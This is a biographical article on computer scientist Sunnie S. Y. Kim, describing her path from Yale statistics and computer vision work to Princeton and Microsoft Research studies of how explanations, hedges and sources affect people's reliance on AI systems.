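# Sunnie S. Y. Kim: career and research from Yale and Princeton to Apple and Microsoft Research

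## Career outline, study at Yale and first computer vision research in Chicago

Sunnie S. Y. Kim is a computer scientist who studies how people understand artificial intelligence (AI) systems and when they rely on them too much. By August 2026 she was a Senior Researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, in the FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI) group. Microsoft Research describes her focus as responsible AI, human-AI interaction and AI evaluation, with an emphasis on risks that arise in use, such as overreliance. She first worked in statistics and computer vision, and began running experiments with human participants during her PhD at Princeton.

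Kim gives the dates of her earlier posts in a CV of February 2025; the jobs at Apple and Microsoft came after it.

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | Undergraduate, statistics and data science | Yale University |
| 2017–2019 | Data team lead, Environmental Performance Index | Yale Center for Environmental Law and Policy |
| 2019–2020 | Visiting student | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) |
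| 2020–2025 | PhD student, computer science | Princeton University |
| 2023 | PhD research intern | Microsoft Research, FATE group |
| From 2025 | Research scientist | Apple |
| By August 2026 | Senior Researcher | Microsoft Research, FATE group |

### Terms

Computer vision researchers build systems that recognise, segment or generate images. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computer systems, often through interviews and experiments. Kim has published at computer vision conferences, at CHI (the main HCI conference) and at FAccT (the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency). She writes on her home page that she enjoys organising events that connect the AI and HCI communities.

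A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on text, that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. Explainable AI is research on methods that show people why a model gave a particular output. In computer vision, an "explanation" is an account of why a model made a prediction, such as a photograph with the decisive region highlighted, but in an LLM's answer it means the supporting details, which need not reflect how the model reached the answer. Human-centered evaluation means judging an AI system or an explanation by what it does for the people who use it, measured with human participants.

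Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while reliance is adopting the system's output, which researchers often measure as agreement with its answer. A driver in an unfamiliar city may rely on a navigation app without trusting it much, because they have no better guide. The same driver may come to think the app excellent and still ignore it on the way home from work, out of habit. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, or delegating to a system what people should not delegate to it. A driver who follows the app onto a closed road is overrelying on it. Appropriate reliance is adopting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so an experiment that measures it has to include both right and wrong outputs.

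### Yale

Kim studied at Yale on a Korean Presidential Science Scholarship, worth $200,000 over four years. She graduated magna cum laude in 2018 with a Bachelor of Science in Statistics and Data Science and distinction in the major. John Lafferty, a machine learning researcher, advised her senior thesis.

Alongside her degree, Kim led the data team for the Environmental Performance Index from 2017 to 2019, under Jay Emerson. Researchers at Yale and Columbia use the index to compare countries' environmental records regularly. For the 2018 edition they ranked 180 countries on 24 indicators in ten categories, including air quality, fisheries and heavy metals, according to Columbia Climate School's *2018 Environmental Performance Index (EPI)*. The categories serve two policy objectives, environmental health and ecosystem vitality. The researchers scored each country by how close it had come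 to a target, which makes it easier to compare countries with their economic and regional peers, according to NASA's description of the dataset. Kim says she built the full data pipeline and led the analysis. The team presented the results at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2018. Coauthor Alexander de Sherbinin told State of the Planet (2018), a Columbia news site, that richer countries with better governance tended to score higher, though scores also varied among affluent countries.

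Kim's first journal article was a psychology experiment. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Which grades are better, A's and C's, or all B's?*, showed participants the transcripts of two invented high school students with the same grade average, 3.4 out of 4.0. One student's grades ranged from top marks to C+, while the other's were more even. Asked which student to admit based on the transcripts alone, 78.6% of 126 online workers, 65.3% of 150 undergraduates and 77.2% of 101 admissions officers chose the one with even grades. Many participants wrongly remembered that student as having the higher average, but in each group, most of those who thought the averages were equal also preferred the even grades. However, undergraduates were almost equally divided when the uneven transcript showed a clear talent for the sciences or the humanities, and 59.6% of laypeople favoured the uneven student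 when neither transcript contained a grade below A-.

Kim also worked with Lafferty and biologists at Yale on a paper published in January 2022, when Kim was already at Princeton. In *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether the task of detecting objects on a collision course could by itself explain the structure of a type of fruit fly neuron that does this. They built small networks that received motion signals in four directions, as the neuron does, and trained them to distinguish simulated collisions from near misses, retreating objects and rotating scenes. Training produced two nearly opposite designs. One favoured edges moving outward from the centre of view, like the fly's neuron, and the other was roughly the reverse. A single unit of the reverse design detected collisions better, but the gap closed as the researchers added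 units, and a fly has more than 200 of these neurons. The fly-like networks also reproduced many recorded responses of the real neuron, although the researchers had used no neural recordings in training. It is less certain how far the result applies to living flies, because collisions made up a quarter of the training examples, far more than a fly would encounter, and the researchers acknowledge that this proportion affects what the networks learn.

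### Changing shape as well as texture

Kim spent 2019 to 2020 as a visiting student at TTIC, a computer science institute, where Greg Shakhnarovich advised her. Siebel Scholars, a fellowship programme that later gave her an award, calls this a gap year before graduate school. She also co-founded and taught a Girls Who Code programme at TTIC. Her two papers with Shakhnarovich are both on computer vision.

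The earlier one is about style transfer, the task of redrawing one picture, the content image, in the style of another. Leon Gatys and colleagues had established the usual approach, which uses a neural network already trained to classify photographs. The shallow layers of such a network capture colour and texture, and the deeper layers capture what the picture shows. An algorithm can therefore adjust the pixels of a new picture until its shallow features have the same statistics as those of the style image while its deeper features stay close to those of the content image. This hardly changes the shapes, so a portrait restyled after Modigliani gets his colours and brushwork but keeps the sitter's proportions, and it tends to look like a filtered photograph.

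In *Deformable Style Transfer* (2020), Kim, Kolkin and colleagues added a way to bend the picture. Their method first finds corresponding points in the two images, such as the corner of an eye in each. An existing algorithm, Neural Best-Buddies, proposes hundreds of pairs of points whose deep features are each other's nearest match. The method keeps at most 80 strong pairs, spaced at least ten pixels apart. It then rotates, scales and shifts the style image's points to fit the content image as closely as possible, and discards pairs whose paths cross, since these would tear the picture. Each remaining pair gives a starting point and a target. A smooth interpolation called a thin-plate spline extends the movement of these points to every pixel.

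Simply dragging the points to their targets produced ugly distortions, so the researchers let the algorithm choose the warp and the texture together. It searches for the restyled picture $X$ and the point movements $\theta$ that make this sum as small as possible:

$$S(X) + S(X_\theta) + \alpha K(X) + \beta D(\theta) + \gamma R(\theta)$$

Here $X_\theta$ is the final output, the restyled picture after warping. $S$ measures the mismatch with the style image, and it appears twice, before and after the warp, so that the texture suits the new shapes. $K$ measures the mismatch with the content image and keeps the scene recognisable. $D$ is the average distance between the chosen points' final positions and their targets, and $R$ penalises neighbouring pixels that move in different directions. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the last three terms count. Raising $\beta$ or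 lowering $\gamma$ allows a stronger deformation.

To test the method, Kim and her coauthors added the warp to two existing methods, Gatys's and the newer STROTSS, by Kolkin, Salavon and Shakhnarovich, and tried three strengths of deformation with each. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the results for 75 pairs of images. In one task, 123 people rated whether the output still showed the same scene as the original. In the other, 103 people saw an output with the warp and one without, and chose the one that better matched the style image. They clearly preferred the warped output at every strength, and the ratings for content fell only a little.

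By an automatic measure, the warp made the style match slightly worse, though people who looked at the pictures disagreed. On 185 pairs of outputs, the STROTSS style loss, which should be lower when the style matches better, was on average 7% higher for the warped pictures. The authors called this surprising. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since plain STROTSS minimizes that same loss with fewer competing goals.

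The method needed two images of the same kind of thing in roughly the same pose, and it failed when the matching points were wrong or too sparse, or when the scene was too complex. Kim and colleagues judged their portraits competitive with those of two systems built specially for faces, but they relied on their own visual comparison, without a vote by outside participants. Four months later, Hall (2020) pursued the same goal in *Geometric Style Transfer*, using one network to warp the picture and then a second to add the texture. Separating the steps let users take the shapes from one artwork and the texture from another.

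### Finding an object without labels

The other paper, *Information-Theoretic Segmentation by Inpainting Error Maximization* (Savarese, Kim and colleagues, 2020), dates from December 2020, after Kim had moved to Princeton. It addresses segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object and which to the background. Researchers usually train a network for this on many images outlined by hand. The paper's method needs no outlines, and its basic version needs no training at all.

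Their idea starts from inpainting, which means filling in a hidden part of a picture from the visible part. If a mask covers only the middle of a bird, the feathers still visible around its edge allow a fair guess at what is hidden. If the mask is too large, it also covers some of the surrounding leaves, which help in guessing the rest of the background. When the mask fits the bird exactly, the bird and the background each provide little information about the other. The best mask should therefore be the one that makes inpainting least accurate in both directions.

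In information theory, the mutual information $I(F,B)$ measures how much the object region $F$ reveals about the background $B$. Minimising it directly does not work, because an empty region reveals nothing and would score perfectly. The researchers divided by the entropy $H$ of each region, a measure of how much uncertainty it contains:

$$C(F,B) = \frac{I(F,B)}{H(F)} + \frac{I(F,B)}{H(B)} = 2 - \left(\frac{H(F|B)}{H(F)} + \frac{H(B|F)}{H(B)}\right)$$

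An empty region has almost no entropy, so the division largely removes the reward for choosing one. $C$ is small when the bracketed sum is large. The numerator of each fraction is the uncertainty left in one region after seeing the other. The researchers approximated it by the inpainting error, and the denominator by the region's area. Their inpainting was little more than a blur, filling each hidden pixel with a weighted average of the visible pixels near it.

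The search begins with a square mask in the middle of the image. At each step, the algorithm places every pixel on the mask's edge inside or outside the mask, whichever increases the total error, and then smooths the outline. A penalty discourages regions with very mixed colours. The mask is finished after 150 steps, and a single graphics card could process about 1,000 small images in under two minutes. For a collection of similar pictures, the researchers could also train a segmentation network on the 8,000 masks with the highest inpainting error, treating them as if they were human labels.

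Savarese and colleagues compared the results with GrabCut, a classic algorithm from 2004, and with ReDO and PerturbGAN, two recent methods that learn to separate objects by generating images. The scores below are intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and reference masks share, as a percentage of the area that either covers.

| Method | Flowers | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
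| GrabCut | 69.2 | 36.0 | 57.6 |
| PerturbGAN | – | 38.0 | 54.0 |
| ReDO | 76.4 | 42.6 | – |
| Inpainting error alone | 76.8 | 52.2 | 65.1 |
| With the trained network | 78.9 | 55.1 | 68.5 |

The basic method barely outperformed ReDO on flowers. Its lead was widest on birds, but the researchers had used a separate part of the bird dataset to guide the design, which may have helped. The reference masks for flowers and cars came from other algorithms, so the scores for those two datasets partly measure agreement between algorithms. The masks became considerably worse when the researchers replaced the crude blur with state-of-the-art inpainting systems.

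## Doctoral research at Princeton on fairness and on testing explanations with people

At Princeton, Kim joined the Visual AI Lab of Olga Russakovsky, a computer vision researcher. According to Princeton University, Russakovsky also chairs the board of the nonprofit AI4ALL. Vikram Ramaswamy, a doctoral student there until 2023 and later a member of Princeton's teaching faculty, led the papers on fairness and on concept-based explanations. Ruth Fong, also on the teaching faculty, worked with Kim on most of the studies of explanations described below. Kim interviewed users of a bird identification app with Andrés Monroy-Hernández, an HCI researcher, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton who then moved to Intel Labs.

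A National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship supported Kim from 2022 to 2025. In 2024 she received the Siebel Scholars award and MIT's Rising Stars recognition in electrical engineering and computer science.

### Balancing the training data with paired pictures

Kim's work with the lab began with fairness. A classifier trained to spot hats in photographs may learn to rely on glasses, because people often wear hats and sunglasses together outdoors. It may then miss a hat on someone without glasses. If it relies on gender or age in the same way, it becomes less accurate for one group of people. Researchers call the attribute the classifier should recognise the "target", and the attribute its answer should not depend on "protected".

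Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, tried to break the link by adding artificial photographs to the training data. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a realistic picture. A GAN learns the biases in its own training photographs, so shifting the vector in the direction that adds glasses tends to add a hat too. The researchers found a shift that adds or removes the glasses without changing the hat.

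They first trained two linear classifiers on latent vectors. For a vector $z$, the target score is $h_t(z)=w_t^Tz+b_t$ and the protected score is $h_g(z)=w_g^Tz+b_g$. Here $w_t$ and $w_g$ are directions of length 1, along which the hat score and the glasses score rise fastest, and $b_t$ and $b_g$ are constants. The researchers wanted a second vector $z'$ with the same target score and the opposite protected score. Many vectors meet both conditions, and the one nearest to $z$ is

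$$z' = z - 2\left(\frac{w_g^Tz+b_g}{1-(w_g^Tw_t)^2}\right)\left(w_g-(w_g^Tw_t)\,w_t\right)$$

The last bracket is the glasses direction minus the part of it that points towards hats. Multiplying it by $w_t^T$ gives $w_t^Tw_g-(w_g^Tw_t)(w_t^Tw_t)$, which is zero because $w_t^Tw_t=1$. The shift is therefore at right angles to the hat direction and doesn't change the hat score. Multiplying the bracket by $w_g^T$ gives $1-(w_g^Tw_t)^2$, which cancels the denominator, so the glasses score changes by $-2h_g(z)$ and ends at $-h_g(z)$.

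This proof covers only the linear scores, so the picture itself can still change in unwanted ways. When the researchers ran an ordinary image classifier on the pairs, its target score changed most for rare combinations. Masculine faces with arched eyebrows made up 2.3% of the training photographs, and creating one changed the eyebrow score by 0.41. Creating a feminine face without arched eyebrows, a common combination, changed it by only 0.094. The classifier makes more mistakes on rare combinations, which may explain part of the difference.

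The team tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, using perceived gender as the main protected attribute. They added 160,000 generated pairs to about 163,000 real photographs. For the 14 attributes with the most reliable labels, the average gap between men and women in how often the classifier missed the attribute fell from 16.7 to 13.9 percentage points. Average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell from 83.9 to 83.0. The 2.8-point improvement in the gap is smaller than the margin of error, which is about five points either way on each gap. But the pairing mattered, since adding generated pictures without their counterparts left the classifier less fair than adding none.

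The method did worse on attributes for which one gender supplied about 70% or more of the positive examples. On these, it left a gap of 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for an earlier technique from the same lab that learns a separate classifier for each gender and combines them. Some labels also depended on gender. Men whom the annotators labelled as young looked much older than women with the same label.

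In 2021 Kim published a replication of a method for reducing contextual bias, the tendency to recognise an object by its usual surroundings. She wrote it with Russakovsky and two undergraduates she mentored, Sharon Zhang and Nicole Meister.

### HIVE: can people use the explanations?

Kim next tested explanations on people. Researchers had mostly judged heatmaps, which highlight the regions that mattered to a prediction, by automatic measures such as overlap with the object in the picture. For other kinds of explanation, they often just showed a few good examples. In *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) designed tasks for comparing very different explanations by how much they help a person.

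They chose four methods. GradCAM takes an existing classifier and produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed to its prediction. BagNet also produces a heatmap, but it is itself a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the image and predicts the class with the highest total. ProtoPNet compares parts of a photograph with prototypes, small patches of training photographs that it has learned to treat as typical of a class. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and follows one branch or the other depending on whether the photograph contains a match.

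The researchers ran 19 studies with 950 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 in each study. Most studies used photographs of birds, because few people can tell 200 species apart, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations. They also simplified the explanations from the two prototype methods. A full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with heatmaps, scores and weights. A ProtoTree explanation can run to ten decisions, and participants made only the last two.

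In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The results for birds were as follows.

| Method | Believed the prediction when it was right | Believed it when it was wrong | Chose the correct option when the model was right | Chose the correct option when the model was wrong |
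|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

One reason to show people an explanation is to help them catch the model's mistakes, but an explanation cannot do this if it is nearly as convincing for a wrong answer as for a right one. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80 out of 100 birds. At the GradCAM rates, a user would accept about 58 of the right answers and 13 of the wrong ones. About 81% of the accepted answers would be right, hardly better than the 80% from accepting everything, and the user would have rejected 22 right answers.

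GradCAM scored a much higher 71.2% in the distinction task, but only when the model was right. When it was wrong, 53.6% of participants could tell which species the model had chosen, but they did little better than chance at finding the correct one. The heatmaps were therefore almost no help in deciding whether to believe the model. GradCAM's score also fell to 51.2% on photographs of everyday objects.

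Kim and colleagues attribute the high rates of belief to confirmation bias. No group judged the predictions without explanations, so the study cannot show how much of the belief the explanations caused. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, because the species names were hidden. Some participants may simply have tended to say yes.

Other results also suggest that explanations should not be judged by impression or by formula. Automatic measures of heatmap quality barely correlated with participants' confidence in the predictions. ProtoTree's scores for how well a prototype matched the photograph barely correlated with participants' own ratings (0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). Participants still valued explanations. To switch to a model without them, they wanted its accuracy to be 6.2% higher on average for low-risk uses and 10.9% higher for high-risk ones.

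The researchers acknowledge that 50 people per study is a small sample and that crowd workers judging birds are very different from real users with a real task. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises other objections about the prototype methods. It argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, that some prototypes mean little alone, and that HIVE hides the activation values and groups prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models reach a decision. The first objection weakens the comparison of similarity ratings more than the distinction task, where participants only chose one of four options. The last objection is harder to answer because a fuller explanation might have helped, although the full ProtoTree overwhelmed participants in pilot studies.

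### How many concepts people can handle

A heatmap marks a region of an image without naming what is in it, whereas a concept-based explanation names concepts and usually gives each one a positive or negative weight. One explanation for the prediction "bedroom" combined 37 concepts, including bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5) and, oddly, sky (+1.3). Researchers produce these explanations by running the model on a second set of images, in which people have labelled the concepts, and looking for concepts that go with each prediction.

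Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that the choice of the second set of images strongly affects the result. For the same model, "dog" was among the top concepts for cornfields with a set in which 12.0% of images contained dogs, but not with one in which 0.5% did. Many concepts were also harder for a network to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. All five main concepts for "bathroom", including toilet and shower, were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, which makes it doubtful that the model recognises a bathroom by first recognising them.

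The team then adapted HIVE for a study with 125 crowd workers. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and the interface used their ticks to calculate a score for each of four scenes. The highest-scoring scene counted as their prediction of the model's output. Another group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct prediction of the model's output | Median time per image |
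|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Participants took more time with longer lists of concepts but were no more accurate, and even with the shortest list they did barely better than with example photographs. When told how often explanations of each length matched the model, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Existing methods used between 112 and 1,197 concepts.

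Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32 concepts. That figure comes mainly from participants' stated preferences, because recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts and was not tested above 32. The researchers expect the recognition results to hold for experts too, but think a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list than a crowd worker would.

### Interviews with Merlin users

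Kim and her coauthors had written in the HIVE paper that an ideal study would involve the users of a real application. They found such an application in Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. In July and August 2022 they interviewed 20 regular users for about an hour each. The participants ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to ornithologists, and from people who did not know that Merlin uses AI to people who build AI systems. The interviews led to two papers.

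In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) asked what these users wanted from explanations. The paper received an Honorable Mention at CHI 2023. Participants said they were curious about almost every question on a list about the AI, but half would not make much effort to get the answers, and one did not want to "ruin the mystique". They were more interested in information they could use. Several wanted to see how confident the app was, and one wanted it to mark the part of a recording where it had detected each species.

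The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they drew mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for three real identifications, two of them wrong. Seven participants said they would use explanations to decide when to believe the app. Twice as many hoped to become better at identifying birds themselves. Others wanted to learn to take photographs that would make it easier for the app to identify the bird, which gave the paper its title. Three with AI expertise wanted to send corrections to the developers.

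Fourteen of the 20 participants liked prototypes best, because birders also compare parts of a bird, such as the bill or wing. Many complained that the heatmaps were too coarse and just highlighted the whole bird. But in HIVE, participants had done better with GradCAM's heatmaps than with either prototype method when the model was right. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and a hand-drawn mock-up can be tidier than a real explanation. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat a preference for an explanation as evidence that it helps. Some Merlin users saw this danger, and one warned that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would harm people who were trying to learn.

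The second paper, *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), adopted a definition of trust from research on organisations, in which trusting someone means being willing to be vulnerable to what they do. By this standard, an experiment in which participants have nothing to lose measures confidence rather than trust, even if the questionnaire uses the word "trust". Merlin users had a little to lose, because a mistake could disappoint them, teach them something false or put a wrong sighting into scientific records.

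Most participants trusted the app and thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten, partly because they respected the Cornell lab. But they did not accept every answer. They considered whether the species was common in the area, compared their photograph with the reference pictures, or looked for a bird that the app had identified only by sound. Four disregarded results they could not confirm. Three who knew little about birds said they had no way to judge, and one of them said the app had seemed perfect but that they would not know if it made mistakes. A survey that asked only about trust would not have shown this difference in how people relied on the app.

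Kim and colleagues also described two higher-stakes situations. In one, a vet needs to know the species of a sick bird before treating it. Some participants thought Merlin was worth trying if someone checked the answer. Others objected that sick birds are often young and hard to identify, or that the app had probably not learned from pictures of sick birds. The other situation was a game show with money at stake. Several participants would use Merlin if time was short or if they had to identify a sound, but would otherwise prefer a field guide or other birders.

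These were hypothetical choices about a mostly low-stakes app. The researchers spoke only to active users, so both papers leave out people who had tried Merlin and stopped using it, perhaps because they did not trust it. Some combinations of bird and AI knowledge had only one or two participants.

### Making explanations interactive

Some Merlin users had found explanations cluttered, and others wanted to know why a region mattered. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tested whether interactive controls could help. Indu Panigrahi was a master's student whom Kim mentored. The team built mock-ups of heatmap, concept and prototype explanations for bird photographs, each in one static and three interactive versions. The first interactive version had a slider that hid less important parts. The second had an overlay that named or located a part of the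 bird when users pointed at it. The third had menus that let users edit the bird, for example by changing its wing colour, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

The 24 participants, who varied in their knowledge of birds and machine learning, tried all 12 versions. They preferred the overlays to the static versions and the editing menus. Half found the editing overwhelming because six menus with two options each produced 64 possible birds, but 20 of the 24 found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one feature at a time and then changed it back. The researchers recommend limiting users to one edit at a time and starting from a clear static view.

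Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions. The study did not measure whether interaction helped anyone catch a wrong prediction, and participants had only about two minutes with each explanation. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users might keep editing a picture until the explanation matches what they already believe. A 2024 workshop paper that Kim wrote with Giang Nguyen and others did look at accuracy. According to its title, letting people guide where a model looks does not always improve their combined results.

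### Workshops

Kim and several of these coauthors also organised workshops at vision and HCI conferences. Kim helped run the Explainable AI for Computer Vision workshop at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Ramaswamy co-organised it all three years, Fong in 2023, and Panigrahi in 2024 and 2025. Kim also helped organise the Women in Computer Vision workshop at CVPR 2023, and an online community for explainable AI researchers from 2022 to 2023. At CHI 2024, she worked with Watkins, Upol Ehsan and others on the Human-Centered Explainable AI workshop, which covered explanations in the era of LLMs that year.

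## The Microsoft internship and experiments on reliance on language models

In 2023 Kim was a PhD research intern in the FATE group at Microsoft Research, where Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Q. Vera Liao supervised her. Until then, her research on explanations had been about image models. Her first paper on LLMs, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), came out of the internship, and according to the paper she did most of the work at Microsoft. She still worked on computer vision, later including the interactive explanations for bird photographs, but her main experiments in her last years at Princeton were about answers in text.

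In HIVE, participants believed most of the wrong predictions they saw with an explanation. LLMs raise a similar problem because they can write fluent supporting details for a wrong answer. In 2023, a lawyer submitted a court brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. In the new experiments, Kim and her coauthors compared answers with and without the feature they were testing, which they had not done in HIVE.

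### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim and colleagues tested whether opening a doubtful answer with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", makes people more careful. They also tested whether a first-person hedge works better than an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but". They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk in September 2023. They received 656 complete responses and excluded 252 under rules fixed beforehand, which left 404 people.

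Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including a web search. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The researchers had taken these from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and barely changed them. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw answers that began with "Yes" or "No". For the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead, written in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging did not indicate whether an answer was right.

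| Measure | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the system's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People who never saw the system's answers gave the same answers 58.4% of the time, so only agreement above that level suggests reliance. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and confidence and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges changed all three in the same directions, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

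Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective of a hedge matters. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that hedging matters at all, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement, confidence or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on agreement. Participants in that group agreed with 84.7% of plain answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, while agreement in the first-person group fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant drop. Perhaps the first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers, which would fit with their weaker desire to use it.

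A hedge also has a cost, because it can put people off a right answer. In the first-person group, hedging raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the system was right. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is wrong, a hedge improves accuracy on average when

$$8.4p > 3.0(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is above about 26%. Impersonal hedges gained 15.2 points on wrong answers and lost 11.7 on right ones, so their threshold is about 43%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. Still, hedges should do more good in a system that places them mainly on wrong answers.

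The group without AI did best. They used a web search for 92.9% of their answers, compared with 19.1% in the group with plain answers, and they took less time. The system's high error rate explains much of this. The system helped people on the questions it got right (88.5% of answers were correct, compared with 77.9% without it) and misled them on the others (33.0%, compared with 64.7%). At those rates, a system that was right more than about 75% of the time would have improved overall accuracy.

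Kaitlyn Zhou and others tested many more wordings on trivia questions at about the same time. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". Kim's hedges had a much weaker effect, possibly because a full answer with links followed them.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

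Kim's next project was with Vaughan, Liao, Russakovsky and Tania Lombrozo, a Princeton psychologist who studies explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a study of 16 people using ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person answered three questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants agreed with it in nine. The researchers then had participants try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19.

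Participants who caught a mistake had often checked a source or noticed a contradiction. One question was about putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the amount on each following square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant realised this only after checking the sources. Nine of the 16 participants thought the supporting details described, at least to some extent, how ChatGPT had reached its answer, which users cannot verify from the text.

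The researchers used these sessions to choose which features to test in a preregistered experiment with 308 people in August 2024. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw one response to each from a fictional LLM called "Theta". The responses varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included three links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations once. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

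| Response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Answered correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation raised participants' agreement with its right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Participants rated the justification for wrong answers about as highly (5.51 out of 7) as the justification for right ones (5.52). A survey of user satisfaction would therefore not have shown that explanations also increased agreement with wrong answers.

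Sources alone increased agreement with Theta's right answers and reduced agreement with its wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. But they also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92), even though most of those answers were incorrect.

One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's wrong response began with "Yes" and then gave Brazil's population as over 213 million and the continent's as around 430 million. Those figures put Brazil's share at about half, so a reader could catch the error without any outside source. One participant wrote back that "213 isn't two thirds of 430". The right response used almost the same figures to reach the opposite conclusion.

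When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation like this one, 69.7% of participants agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Many participants therefore either missed the contradiction or agreed despite noticing it. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers found these in ChatGPT's text rather than adding them. The lower agreement could therefore partly reflect something else about those three questions, such as a less plausible wrong answer. A stronger test would give some people a consistent explanation and others a contradictory one for the same wrong answer.

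It is also hard to tell whether sources helped because people read them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. However, participants chose whether to click, and the more careful ones might have done better anyway. The links were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

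Theta was right only half the time, which affects the comparison between designs. If people agreed at the same rates with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 74.2% of questions correctly with both features, 72.1% with explanations alone, 69.2% with sources alone and 62.7% with neither. Explanations would then do more good than harm overall, because the system would give few wrong answers for them to support. But the rates of agreement might change as people learned how reliable the system was.

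The researchers drew the questions from two National Geographic Kids books of surprising facts and kept 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. This helps explain why participants found Theta's bare wrong answers more convincing than its right ones. Some of the "right" answers are debatable. One is that our eyes have more than a million moving parts, and its explanation includes the caveat that the individual components may not be moving parts. People who know more about a subject might judge explanations better.

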